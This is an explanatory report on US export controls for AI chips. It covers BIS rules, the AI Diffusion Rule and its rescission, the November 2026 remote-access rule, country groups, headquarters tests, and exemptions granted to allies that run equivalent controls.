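# Exempting allied countries from AI chip export controls: conditions and capability tests

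## How US export law reaches AI chips abroad

US export controls on AI chips determine who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and on what terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Their main target since October 2022 has been China. But American chip companies also sell to Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia, where Chinese companies can obtain the chips or rent time on them. BIS therefore regulates sales to friendly countries too, but eases the requirements for some countries, companies and chip designers, usually on conditions.

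The law changed most recently on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This "November 2026 rule" is an interim final rule, meaning that it binds exporters at once and BIS collects public comments afterwards. Whenever officials grant relief under this rule or its predecessors, they are guessing how the chips will be used once they arrive. The law gives them several ways to make that guess, some much easier to apply than others.

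### The statute and the regulations

Congress granted the power to control exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. BIS uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the controlled goods and the destinations and users of concern, and set out when an exporter must apply for a licence.

The policy statement in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives reasons both for and against controlling exports to allies. It calls for controls on goods that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, where that would harm US security, but only to the extent necessary and after officials have considered the effect on the US economy. It also lists military interoperability with NATO and other close allies among the purposes of export control. It adds that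 controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that unilateral controls generally do less to stop buyers who can find the goods elsewhere. Exempting an ally that runs matching controls therefore has some support in the statute, but the policy statement does not specify which allies qualify or what they must do in return.

The powers listed next are just as open-ended. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce may require licences, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and demand information from Americans and foreigners. A single line allows the Secretary to create exceptions to licensing requirements "as warranted" to further the Act's objectives, and Congress attached no criteria to it. Nearly all the rules that matter to an allied buyer are therefore BIS regulations, which BIS can rewrite quickly, as it did in November 2026.

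### Why the rules bind foreign buyers

US export controls attach to an item and follow it, so they can apply to a computer that a buyer in Munich or São Paulo already owns. The U.S. Code directs the President to control three kinds of movement, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons".

An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. Section 4801 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines an in-country transfer as a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. For example, sending a chip from California to a distributor in Germany is an export. If the distributor sells it to a data centre in Brazil, that is a reexport, and if the data centre later hands it to another Brazilian firm, that is an in-country transfer. The person making each one has to work out whether it needs a licence.

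The definition of a transfer includes a change of use, so a transfer can occur without the chip moving. BIS relies on this in the November 2026 rule. If a data centre abroad starts selling large amounts of computing time to a company headquartered in China, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the data centre's operator had no part in the original import. Whether ECRA permits this is disputed. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR.

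Most advanced chips never pass through the United States. TSMC fabricates Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, in Taiwan, and a server maker may assemble it into a machine in a third country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates such goods through the foreign direct product rule. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major equipment is such a product.

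Paragraph (h) of that section contains a version for advanced computing, which works in two steps. The fullest text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the January 2025 regulation that last rewrote the paragraph.

1. *Product.* The item must be an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or related technology that BIS has listed. It must also have the American parentage just described, through either the technology behind it or the plant that made it.
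2. *Destination.* The exporter must know that the item is going to a place within the rule's scope. The January 2025 text set that scope at any location in the world.

US export controls cover nearly all leading-edge AI chips, wherever they are made, because chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it a major development that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while rescinding most of the rest of the January 2025 regulation.

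However, many transactions in foreign-made items that are subject to the EAR need no licence. BIS tells exporters to work out separately whether an item needs one, based on its classification, destination, end use and end user.

### Four results for a shipment

Once an exporter has classified the chip and identified the buyer, the EAR lead to one of four results.

According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a briefing on the November 2026 rule, exporters now need a licence to send the most advanced chips to about 45 countries, up from about 40, and to companies anywhere in the world that are headquartered in China or certain other states. An ordinary sale to a German company with no parent in those states falls under neither requirement. Some buyers in the 45 or so countries are also exempt. Exports to a recipient in Malaysia with an American parent company need no licence if the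 supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Certain named companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are exempt if every end user in the transaction is on BIS's approved list.

A **licence exception** lets an exporter ship items that would otherwise need a licence, without applying for one, if it meets conditions that BIS has set in advance. One that remained in place after November 2026 is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it lets suppliers send controlled chips to private companies abroad that develop, produce or warehouse them, provided that the finished goods are not bound for China, other embargoed countries or Macau. The supplier must record how many items enter and leave each facility and update the records at least every six months.

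**Licence under a review policy.** The exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a policy that states how it is inclined to rule. Under a presumption of approval, which applies to most UAE applications, BIS expects to approve unless it finds a problem. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and can revoke it.

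**Denial.** BIS refuses the application. In a few situations the statute leaves it no choice.

Whether each of these counts as relief depends on what the same shipment would have faced without the concession. The American-owned company in Malaysia has clearly received relief, because a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same chip. The German company doesn't need a licence today either, but mostly because BIS has imposed no country-wide requirement on Germany. Under the January 2025 regulation, which required a licence worldwide, it would have needed an exception. A licence exception is relief by definition. A presumption of approval is partial relief, because approval is likely but the buyer still has to wait while BIS reviews the deal.

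Legal 500 takes case-by-case review to mean that BIS "will be open to issuing licenses". Such review is an improvement for Chinese buyers who used to face presumed denial, but a new burden for allied buyers who used to need no licence. Legal 500 also lists the factors that BIS will weigh in reviewing data centre applications among the rule's unresolved questions, so applicants cannot tell beforehand what would satisfy the agency.

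### Country groups, headquarters and knowledge

Three legal devices do most of the sorting between these results.

BIS places countries in lettered and numbered groups. Close partners are in A:1 and A:5. Countries of concern are in the D groups, which are numbered by the kind of concern. D:1 is for national security, D:4 is for missile technology, and D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong). A country can be in several groups. The licence requirement for advanced chips covers D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the requirement by name.

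Country groups are quick to apply because an exporter need only look up the destination, but this also makes them blunt. BIS justified the five additions by a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the movement of chips from approved recipients to others. Every local buyer is now treated as posing that risk, whatever its own record. Being in a partner group helps some applicants. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that chip designers from outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan cannot become "authorized" designers under the new rule, which shuts out Israeli firms unless BIS has already approved them individually.

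The headquarters test covers any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in", Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the entity itself is located. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, as would a data centre in Frankfurt whose ultimate parent was in Shenzhen. BIS has applied the test to advanced chips since November 2023, when its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. Some exporters came to doubt in 2025 whether the test still applied, and BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. The test can also help a buyer, as with the American-owned recipient in Malaysia.

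The test is weakest where a company's ownership and control are unclear. A parent company's address is usually on record, but minority stakes, nominee shareholders and informal control may not be. Holland & Knight reads a note in the November 2026 rule as requiring exporters to consider control as well as ownership, which would make the test fairer in principle but much harder to apply.

Many licence requirements in the EAR apply only if the exporter knows a particular fact, for instance that a chip is going to a forbidden user. Part 772 defines "knowledge", and variants such as "reason to know", more broadly than in everyday use. The term includes both positive knowledge and awareness of a high probability that the fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them, for example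 by not asking an obvious question.

BIS backs this up with published "Know Your Customer" guidance and a list of red flags. In November 2026 it also began requiring exporters to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's own customer checks to judge who its customers are. If the data centre will not or cannot supply that information, the exporter is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use. BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence for certain items or destinations, which settles any dispute about what the company knew.

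Even so, Morrison Foerster says the data centre requirement depends on what the exporter knows "at the time of the transaction". On that reading, a seller who checked properly in March is not at fault for what the customer decides in September. From then on the legal duty lies with whoever holds the chips, which may be a foreign company with no American staff or assets.

### Measuring a chip

The regulations also need a way of saying how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of its control list, the entry for advanced chips:

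TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would be higher if a manufacturer quoted its speed on very short numbers. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that effect. The count of operations in the notes is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps, because the industry counts each step as two operations.

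Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit speed of about 1,980 trillion gives the same figure, and its 32-bit speed of about 67 trillion gives only about 2,100. BIS uses the highest of these values. Nvidia's data sheets also advertise speeds twice as high for data that contain many zeros, but BIS ignores those.

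Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips. BIS set the threshold for its data centre control at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. This is a theoretical peak. Real clusters perform below it, and how far below depends on memory, networking and the skill of the people running them.

### How the rules got here

Later arrangements either copy or reject the January 2025 regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presented the rule as a way to spread AI through "secure ecosystems", with a ceiling on computing power for most countries. The rule gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of its requirements, but BIS abandoned enforcement before the deadline.

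| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS put advanced computing chips under new controls, with China as the main target. |
| October 2023 | BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies with D:5 or Macau headquarters anywhere. |
| January 2025 | BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement and exceptions for listed allies. |
| May 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
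| January 2026 | BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
| November 2026 | BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, added five countries and restricted remote access. |

Following an executive order, BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in its newest rule where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". It applies the new term to the same chips and the same kinds of model.

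### Testing for capability

Country groups and headquarters locations describe the buyer. A capability-based test instead makes permission depend on what the transfer would enable, which officials can assess by examining the chip, its use, or the resulting AI system.

Chip-based tests measure the hardware, and the main example is total processing performance (TPP). The evidence is available before anyone places an order, and a laboratory can verify it. In January 2026, BIS made independent testing in the United States a condition for sending the H200 and similar chips to China. But these tests work only if computing power is a fair proxy for danger, and the same chip can model protein folding or simulate a warhead.

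A test by use considers what the buyer will do and for whom. The strictest is in ECRA. Americans need a licence for activities that may support nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, and the Secretary must refuse it if the activity "would make a material contribution" to any of them. ECRA also requires something close to a written capability assessment, but only for states that sponsor terrorism. At least 30 days before issuing certain licences for such a state, officials must send Congress an analysis of how the export would affect the state's military capabilities and the regional balance of forces. No such analysis is required for an ordinary sale to a partner country. A milder test, in the November 2026 rule, exempts data centres whose restricted customers use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos.

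The AI Diffusion Rule included a test based on the AI model that the chips would train. BIS controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, which it defined by the amount of computation used to train them. It then applied that definition to chip exports. A recipient in an allied country could get chips under a licence exception only after certifying that it would not rent them out to train such a model for a company from outside the listed allies.

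BIS deleted the model category in November 2026, but it still cites what advanced models could do for weapons development and cyber-espionage to defend the new rule. The trigger for the data centre control, however, is a sum of TPP, which measures hardware.

To apply any of these tests, an official has to be able to answer three practical questions:

- Is the evidence available before shipment?
- Is there a stated threshold, so that two officials with the same file would reach the same answer?
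- Can anyone check the answer afterwards?

A chip's TPP does well on all three, because it is a published figure that BIS compares with a published limit, and it does not change after delivery. "Material contribution" has no numerical threshold, and before shipment much of the evidence about use is likely to come from the buyer. A limit on the resulting model can be exact, but the model does not exist when the chips ship, and checking it later requires records from a training run inside another party's data centre.

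## Which countries and companies are exempt

US exemptions for allied buyers have depended mostly on which country the chips are going to and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. An exporter can usually check both in a few minutes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used these two facts to identify allied buyers, and everyone else needed a licence. Since November 2026, BIS has instead used them to identify the destinations and owners that need a licence, while an ordinary buyer in most of the world needs none.

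### The 18 listed partners

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) exempted the United States' closest partners from the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists them alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

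Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the chips had to be going to a listed place, and the buyer and its ultimate parent both had to have their head offices in listed places. A Dutch company buying for a data centre in Rotterdam would have qualified, but not if the chips were for Lisbon, because Portugal is not on the list. A Portuguese company buying for Rotterdam would also have failed, because of its head office. The exception was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, fifteen months after BIS gave up enforcing it.

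Either company could still have applied for a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that BIS would have presumed approval if the destination was a listed country, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one. A sale with all of these ties would have needed no review.

According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), a notice to exporters about export filing codes, AIA also required the recipient to certify that it would comply with the exception's terms. The main promise was not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced closed models. The exporter would then have entered code C73 and shipped without waiting for BIS.

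On the day of sale, a third party can look up whether a buyer meets the location and ownership conditions, but the certificate is only the buyer's promise about its future conduct. AIA relied on the certificate to address the risk that worried BIS most, that someone would train a powerful model for an outsider on an ally's machines.

### Who was not on the list

The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members. BIS left out the rest, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria, the Czech Republic and the three Baltic states, as well as Switzerland and Israel. Several of the excluded countries are NATO allies, and Poland hosts American troops.

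The omissions were odd by BIS's earlier standards. Poland and Switzerland were both in A:5, the EAR's existing group for close partners, but BIS left them off its shorter list for AI chips. The supplement lists countries without giving criteria, so an excluded government could not tell from the text what it would have to change to qualify.

These countries could still buy chips. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade-law bulletin, explains that BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation of computing power, and then presume denial. A Polish university with a modest order was unlikely to be refused. But a company planning a very large data centre in Warsaw faced a limit that a rival in Berlin did not, even though both could sell to the same customers in the single market.

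The European Commission objected the day BIS released the rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, argued that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. They wanted all member states to be able to buy the chips without limits.

Nvidia objected the same day. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". He argued that it would cover technology already common in gaming computers, do nothing for American security, and weaken the companies that had given the United States its lead. Nvidia sold most of the chips in question, so its forecast of commercial harm was self-interested. The concern about losing buyers to competitors deserves more weight, because a buyer that cannot count on American supply has a reason to look for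 another supplier, even if it never reaches its ceiling.

The Biden administration set out its case in the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The preamble cites an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for non-experts and support powerful offensive cyber operations. It also accepts that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". The rule therefore let chips spread but steered the largest clusters towards places and operators that Washington trusted. In response to the complaint about disruption, BIS pointed out that exporters had time to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply.

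That is a reasonable argument for caring where very large clusters are built, but it doesn't explain why a cluster in Lisbon would be riskier than one in Madrid. The Portuguese government objected to that distinction.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to comply with most of the rule's requirements, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and partner governments were already protesting, according to Morrison Foerster, and BIS gave similar reasons. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not claim that chips sent to third countries were safe from diversion, and on the same day it published guidance warning exporters about diversion schemes. Its eventual replacement for the rule still reflected concern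 about diversion but changed the list of exemptions.

### Five countries that now need a licence

The November 2026 rule removed AIA and its 18 names, and returned the country-wide licence requirement to the D groups, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. (The UAE also keeps a licence requirement, even though BIS moved it into the partner group A:5 in July 2026, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains.)

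Switzerland and Portugal, second-tier in January 2025, are now in the same position as Germany: no country-wide requirement applies to them.

For the five added countries, BIS decides applications case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors concern the country's government rather than the applicant, so a careful Singaporean buyer can do little to improve its case on either.

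BIS reviews exports to these five countries more strictly than exports to some countries it lists as being of concern. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes approval for destinations in D:1 and D:4, and presumes denial for most sales to D:5. Kuwait, which is in D:4 because of missile technology, therefore gets a more lenient standard than Singapore, one of the five and a long-standing security partner of the United States. Countries are in D:1 and D:4 because of old concerns about what their governments might do with sensitive goods, whereas BIS chose the five because of the risk that chips will leak through them to China.

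*Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government insists it does not condone companies using a link with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Two ministries said they were asking Washington how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The same article mentions accusations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and a large Nvidia customer, diverted restricted chips to customers in China. Accusations against one company are weak evidence about a whole country, but they show why BIS looks at business hubs, where a local company can officially be the buyer while someone elsewhere uses the machines.

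The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list without another rule of this size, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Countries such as India and Poland can read this as a warning that their present freedom depends on their conduct. Officials will decide how much evasion counts as tolerance.

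### Recipients with an American parent

In all five countries, the exemption for American-owned recipients applies if either the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, with AI chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company there must apply for one.

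The National Law Review lists what the supplier must put in its monthly report:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and detailed classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, so BIS learns about a shipment from the seller up to about a month after it happens. That is still much more than BIS learns about an ordinary sale to Germany. If BIS inspects a data centre in Johor, it will have a record of how many chips should be there.

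An American parent company should make diversion less likely because BIS can more easily enforce its rules against a company with executives, assets and bank accounts in the United States, so the parent has more to lose if its subsidiary breaks them. That is a fair reason for lighter treatment, but it applies nearly as well to Japanese and British parents, which get no exemption. Under the Diffusion Rule, a parent in any of the listed countries counted in a buyer's favour. The present rule gives that advantage in the five countries only to American parents, which makes it hard for allies to see the exemption as purely a security measure.

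The exemption also does not restrict who rents machines from American owners. An American operator in Johor could sell computing time to Chinese customers. The separate data centre control covers such sales once the volume passes 12 million aggregate TPP.

### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies abroad

An American parent helps a company qualify for an exemption in five countries. The headquarters test counts against a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are.

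In 2025, exporters were unsure whether the test still applied because part of it had moved to a different section of the EAR. BIS first wrote the test as a control on particular buyers, in § 744.23. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce what the Diffusion Rule had added. Exporters could therefore wonder whether sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, still needed a licence.

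BIS said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the promise not to enforce covered only transactions that involved no company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. It added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require data centre operators acting in good faith to stop using or servicing the chips they had. Exporters had by then worked for more than a year without clarity on whether the headquarters test was in force, which BIS could have settled with a short notice.

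In November 2026 BIS went further and explained how it interprets the words "for an entity" in the original control. Under this interpretation, according to Holland & Knight, the control has always covered sales on behalf of a Chinese company as well as sales to one. A sale would therefore always have required a licence if a Chinese company was the real purchaser behind an intermediary, or if it remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the control under this interpretation to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centre deals "contestable", which seems right, because a company that checked its customer's ownership in 2024, found no Chinese parent and shipped was following a natural reading of the text.

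### Approved and authorised chip designers

The location of a company's headquarters also matters when it has chips manufactured. Chip designers usually send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, which may know little about who will end up using the chips. A Chinese designer could use a front company to obtain processors that it could not legally buy as finished products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, presumes that any logic chip made with sufficiently advanced production methods is a restricted data centre chip until someone shows otherwise. The rule appeared within days of the Diffusion Rule and narrowed it. According to Mondaq's *BIS issues export control compliance requirements for semiconductor fabricators*, the AIA licence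 exception would now cover the most powerful chips only if they came from an approved or authorised designer.

An **approved** designer is one named on a list published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies apply, and the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from several departments, decides. An early copy of the list includes American companies such as Apple, Broadcom and Boeing, along with Germany's Infineon and Taiwan's MediaTek.

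An **authorised** designer qualifies without going through that process, mainly by having its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Taiwan is named separately because it is in neither group. The status was meant to cover designers while they sought approval. They were to have it automatically until 13 April 2026, and after that only if they had applied to join the approved list. BIS moved the date to 31 December 2026 in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), under which an applicant keeps authorised status for 180 days.

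Either status gives a foundry a simple way to rebut the presumption. *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*, a law-firm summary of the original rule, explains that the designer supplies a data sheet or statement showing that the chip falls below the controlled performance level. A foundry could also rely on its own attestation, or an approved packaging company's, about the finished chip, for instance that it contained fewer transistors than a set limit. The November 2026 rule removes both attestation options when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five added countries.

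It also adds a requirement that foundries get a licence to ship a chip to any destination if the chip meets the performance threshold and its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

Israeli chip designers that BIS has not approved by name fall outside both categories. Group A:1 consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments agree on common lists of military and dual-use goods to control. Israel follows these lists but is not a member, and it is in neither A:1 nor A:5. These designers must therefore apply for approval and wait, even if their ownership raises no concerns. In the meantime, their foundries need a licence for each controlled chip they ship.

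Israel is in a lesser partner group, A:6, which is exempt from the country-wide licence requirement. An Israeli data centre can therefore buy Nvidia processors without a licence, but an Israeli start-up that has designed a rival processor needs one to get its own chips from the foundry. BIS is concerned about Chinese designers hiding behind foreign companies, but because the rule is based on country groups, it applies to every designer from a non-exempt group, including those with no Chinese designer behind them. The remedy is the approval list, and how much it helps a start-up depends on how fast the committee works.

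### A Polish developer under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI developer in Warsaw, owned by its Polish founders, wants 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for a data centre in Poland and another 1,000 for one in Malaysia. The B200, a faster successor to the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so each order comes to about 36 million aggregate TPP. Later, a company headquartered in Shenzhen buys the developer and wants to place the same orders again.

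| Period | Polish-owned, data centre in Poland | Polish-owned, data centre in Malaysia | Chinese-owned, either site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule as written | Licence; approval presumed within the country's allocation | Licence; approval presumed within the country's allocation | Licence; denial presumed |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No licence | No licence | Licence; denial presumed |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence, unless it serves enough restricted customers | Licence; case by case | Licence; denial presumed |

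Under the Diffusion Rule as written, the developer could not have used AIA at either site, because the list of partners did not include Poland, Malaysia or the country of its head office. The orders were also too large for the exception for small purchases. The developer would have had to apply for two licences, which would probably have been approved as long as the allocations lasted. If it had been headquartered in Berlin, the order for a German site would have needed no licence, and the Malaysian application would have had a presumption of approval regardless of how much Malaysia had already bought.

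From May 2025 to November 2026, BIS did not enforce the worldwide requirement, so only the older rules applied. Poland and Malaysia were outside the D groups, so both orders could go ahead without a licence. Because the regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule, the developer's lawyers were relying on a BIS announcement that contradicted the published text. The Shenzhen takeover would have brought back the licence requirement at once. An exporter might have doubted this in good faith in autumn 2025, but had no excuse for doing so after 31 May 2026.

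Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the order for Poland still needs no licence if the developer uses the chips for itself or for European customers. The supplier must now find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and must warn the developer that a later change to a restricted use would need permission from BIS. Malaysia is on the new list, so that order needs a licence, and the developer's Polish headquarters does not count in its favour. If an American company had bought the developer, the Malaysian order would be exempt, even with the same chips, building and engineers, but the supplier would have to file monthly reports.

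After the Shenzhen takeover, both new orders would almost certainly fail. The status of the 2,000 chips already installed is less clear. The control on changes of use applies when a data centre "starts providing" large amounts of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent. That wording doesn't clearly cover a developer that runs its own machines and only changes owners, but each site has three times the threshold computing power and now serves a company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. A cautious lawyer would apply for a licence. If the takeover came before 19 November 2026, the rule's provision for existing arrangements would presumably apply, and the developer would need to have the licence by 17 February 2027. BIS would review that application case by case, so the developer could be allowed to keep running its old processors but refused permission to buy more.

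## Exemptions in return for equivalent controls or safeguards

Poland had no way to earn a place among the 18 partners BIS named in January 2025, because BIS published no criteria for choosing them. For quantum computers, chipmaking tools and similar goods, but not for AI chips, BIS has given governments more influence by exempting a country once it controls the same items itself.

### License Exception IEC

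In September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide licence requirements on several new technologies. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) lists quantum computing items, chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia and decide by consensus, did not yet control these items. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) therefore calls the new system "plurilateral", meaning that the United States and some allies adopted the controls outside any multilateral regime.

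License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) relieves the countries that joined in. BIS explains in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) that it covers destinations "whose governments have implemented equivalent controls on the same items". An exporter uses it in four steps:

1. Find the item's number on the US control list. Quantum computers, for example, are 4A906.
2. Look up that number in a table on BIS's website.
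3. Check that the table names the destination for that item, and read any limits beside the name.
4. Ship without applying for a licence, unless another rule forbids the sale, such as a restriction on that particular buyer.

*License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists each country only for the items it controls. In the version of 17 September 2024, Italy and the United Kingdom appear beside every item, as does Finland from that date. Germany is listed for quantum computers but not for metal 3D printers (2B910), so a Munich laboratory could import an American quantum computer under IEC but not an American metal printer. The AIA exception for AI chips had no such distinctions.

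Exporters of quantum items to group A:1 did not have to comply until 5 November 2024. The delay gave partner governments 60 days to adopt their own controls before their buyers lost licence-free access.

An exporter can apply IEC in minutes, but it is harder for BIS officials to decide which countries belong in the table. *§ 740.24 Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024) refers readers to the table but gives no criteria for adding or removing a country and does not describe how a government could apply. BIS's summary of the September rule uses the phrase "equivalent technical controls", which suggests that officials compare the technical specifications in the two countries' laws. That comparison would not identify a government that requires a licence for every quantum computer and then approves nearly every sale to China.

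The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changes the table by issuing a new version and amending the regulation to refer to it, as it did in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The regulation does not always refer to the latest version. A BIS web page lists a version dated 2 December 2024 with the note "+ NL NZ SL", apparently for the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia. In April 2025 the regulation still referred to the September version, so Dutch buyers may have been unsure which version applied.

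The September table contains no entry for advanced AI chips (3A090) or computers built around them (4A090). An ally could copy the American performance threshold for chips fairly easily, but the headquarters test and the restrictions on renting out computing power would be harder to copy. An ally that controlled only physical shipments would leave open the route that worries BIS most.

### Chipmaking equipment

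In December 2024 BIS used the ally's own law for a different purpose, to decide when foreign toolmakers must follow American rules. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chipmaking tools sent to China, other D:5 countries or Macau. Blank Rome (2024) points out that the rule reaches tools containing any integrated circuit, wherever it was made, because American technology is so common in chip production. A Japanese machine with one ordinary chip could therefore fall under it.

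BIS then exempted exporters in countries that it names in a supplement to the regulations, and exporters in any country that "has implemented equivalent controls" on the tools in question. In both cases the company and its ultimate parent must have their headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

Unlike IEC, which helps allied buyers, this exemption helps allied sellers. If a Dutch company wants to ship a covered tool from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory, Dutch officials, not BIS, decide whether it may go. BIS is relying on an ally to refuse sales to the country the controls target, which takes more trust than letting the ally buy a quantum computer.

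The list, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), has 33 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and 25 of the EU's 27 members. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland are on it, though BIS left them off its list of AI chip partners six weeks later. It omits South Korea and Taiwan, which were both on the AI chip list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* shows that the list was still in the regulations in December 2025.

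BIS says that governments on the list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have "the authority to control" the most important tools. A country can have that authority without using it, so to be on the list it need not show that it refuses any exports. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but is not on the list, so membership alone cannot explain which countries are.

Countries that are not on the list have more to gain from legislating. A companion rule covers tools for Chinese chipmakers that BIS has singled out on its Entity List, a register of restricted companies. It requires a licence for one group of tools (3B993) shipped from any A:5 country outside the supplement, but only if that country does not control them itself. South Korea is one such country, so if it controlled those tools, Korean toolmakers would no longer need a US licence for them. Taiwanese and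 Singaporean toolmakers need a licence for a much longer list of tools, and the companion rule has no provision for lifting that requirement in return for equivalent controls.

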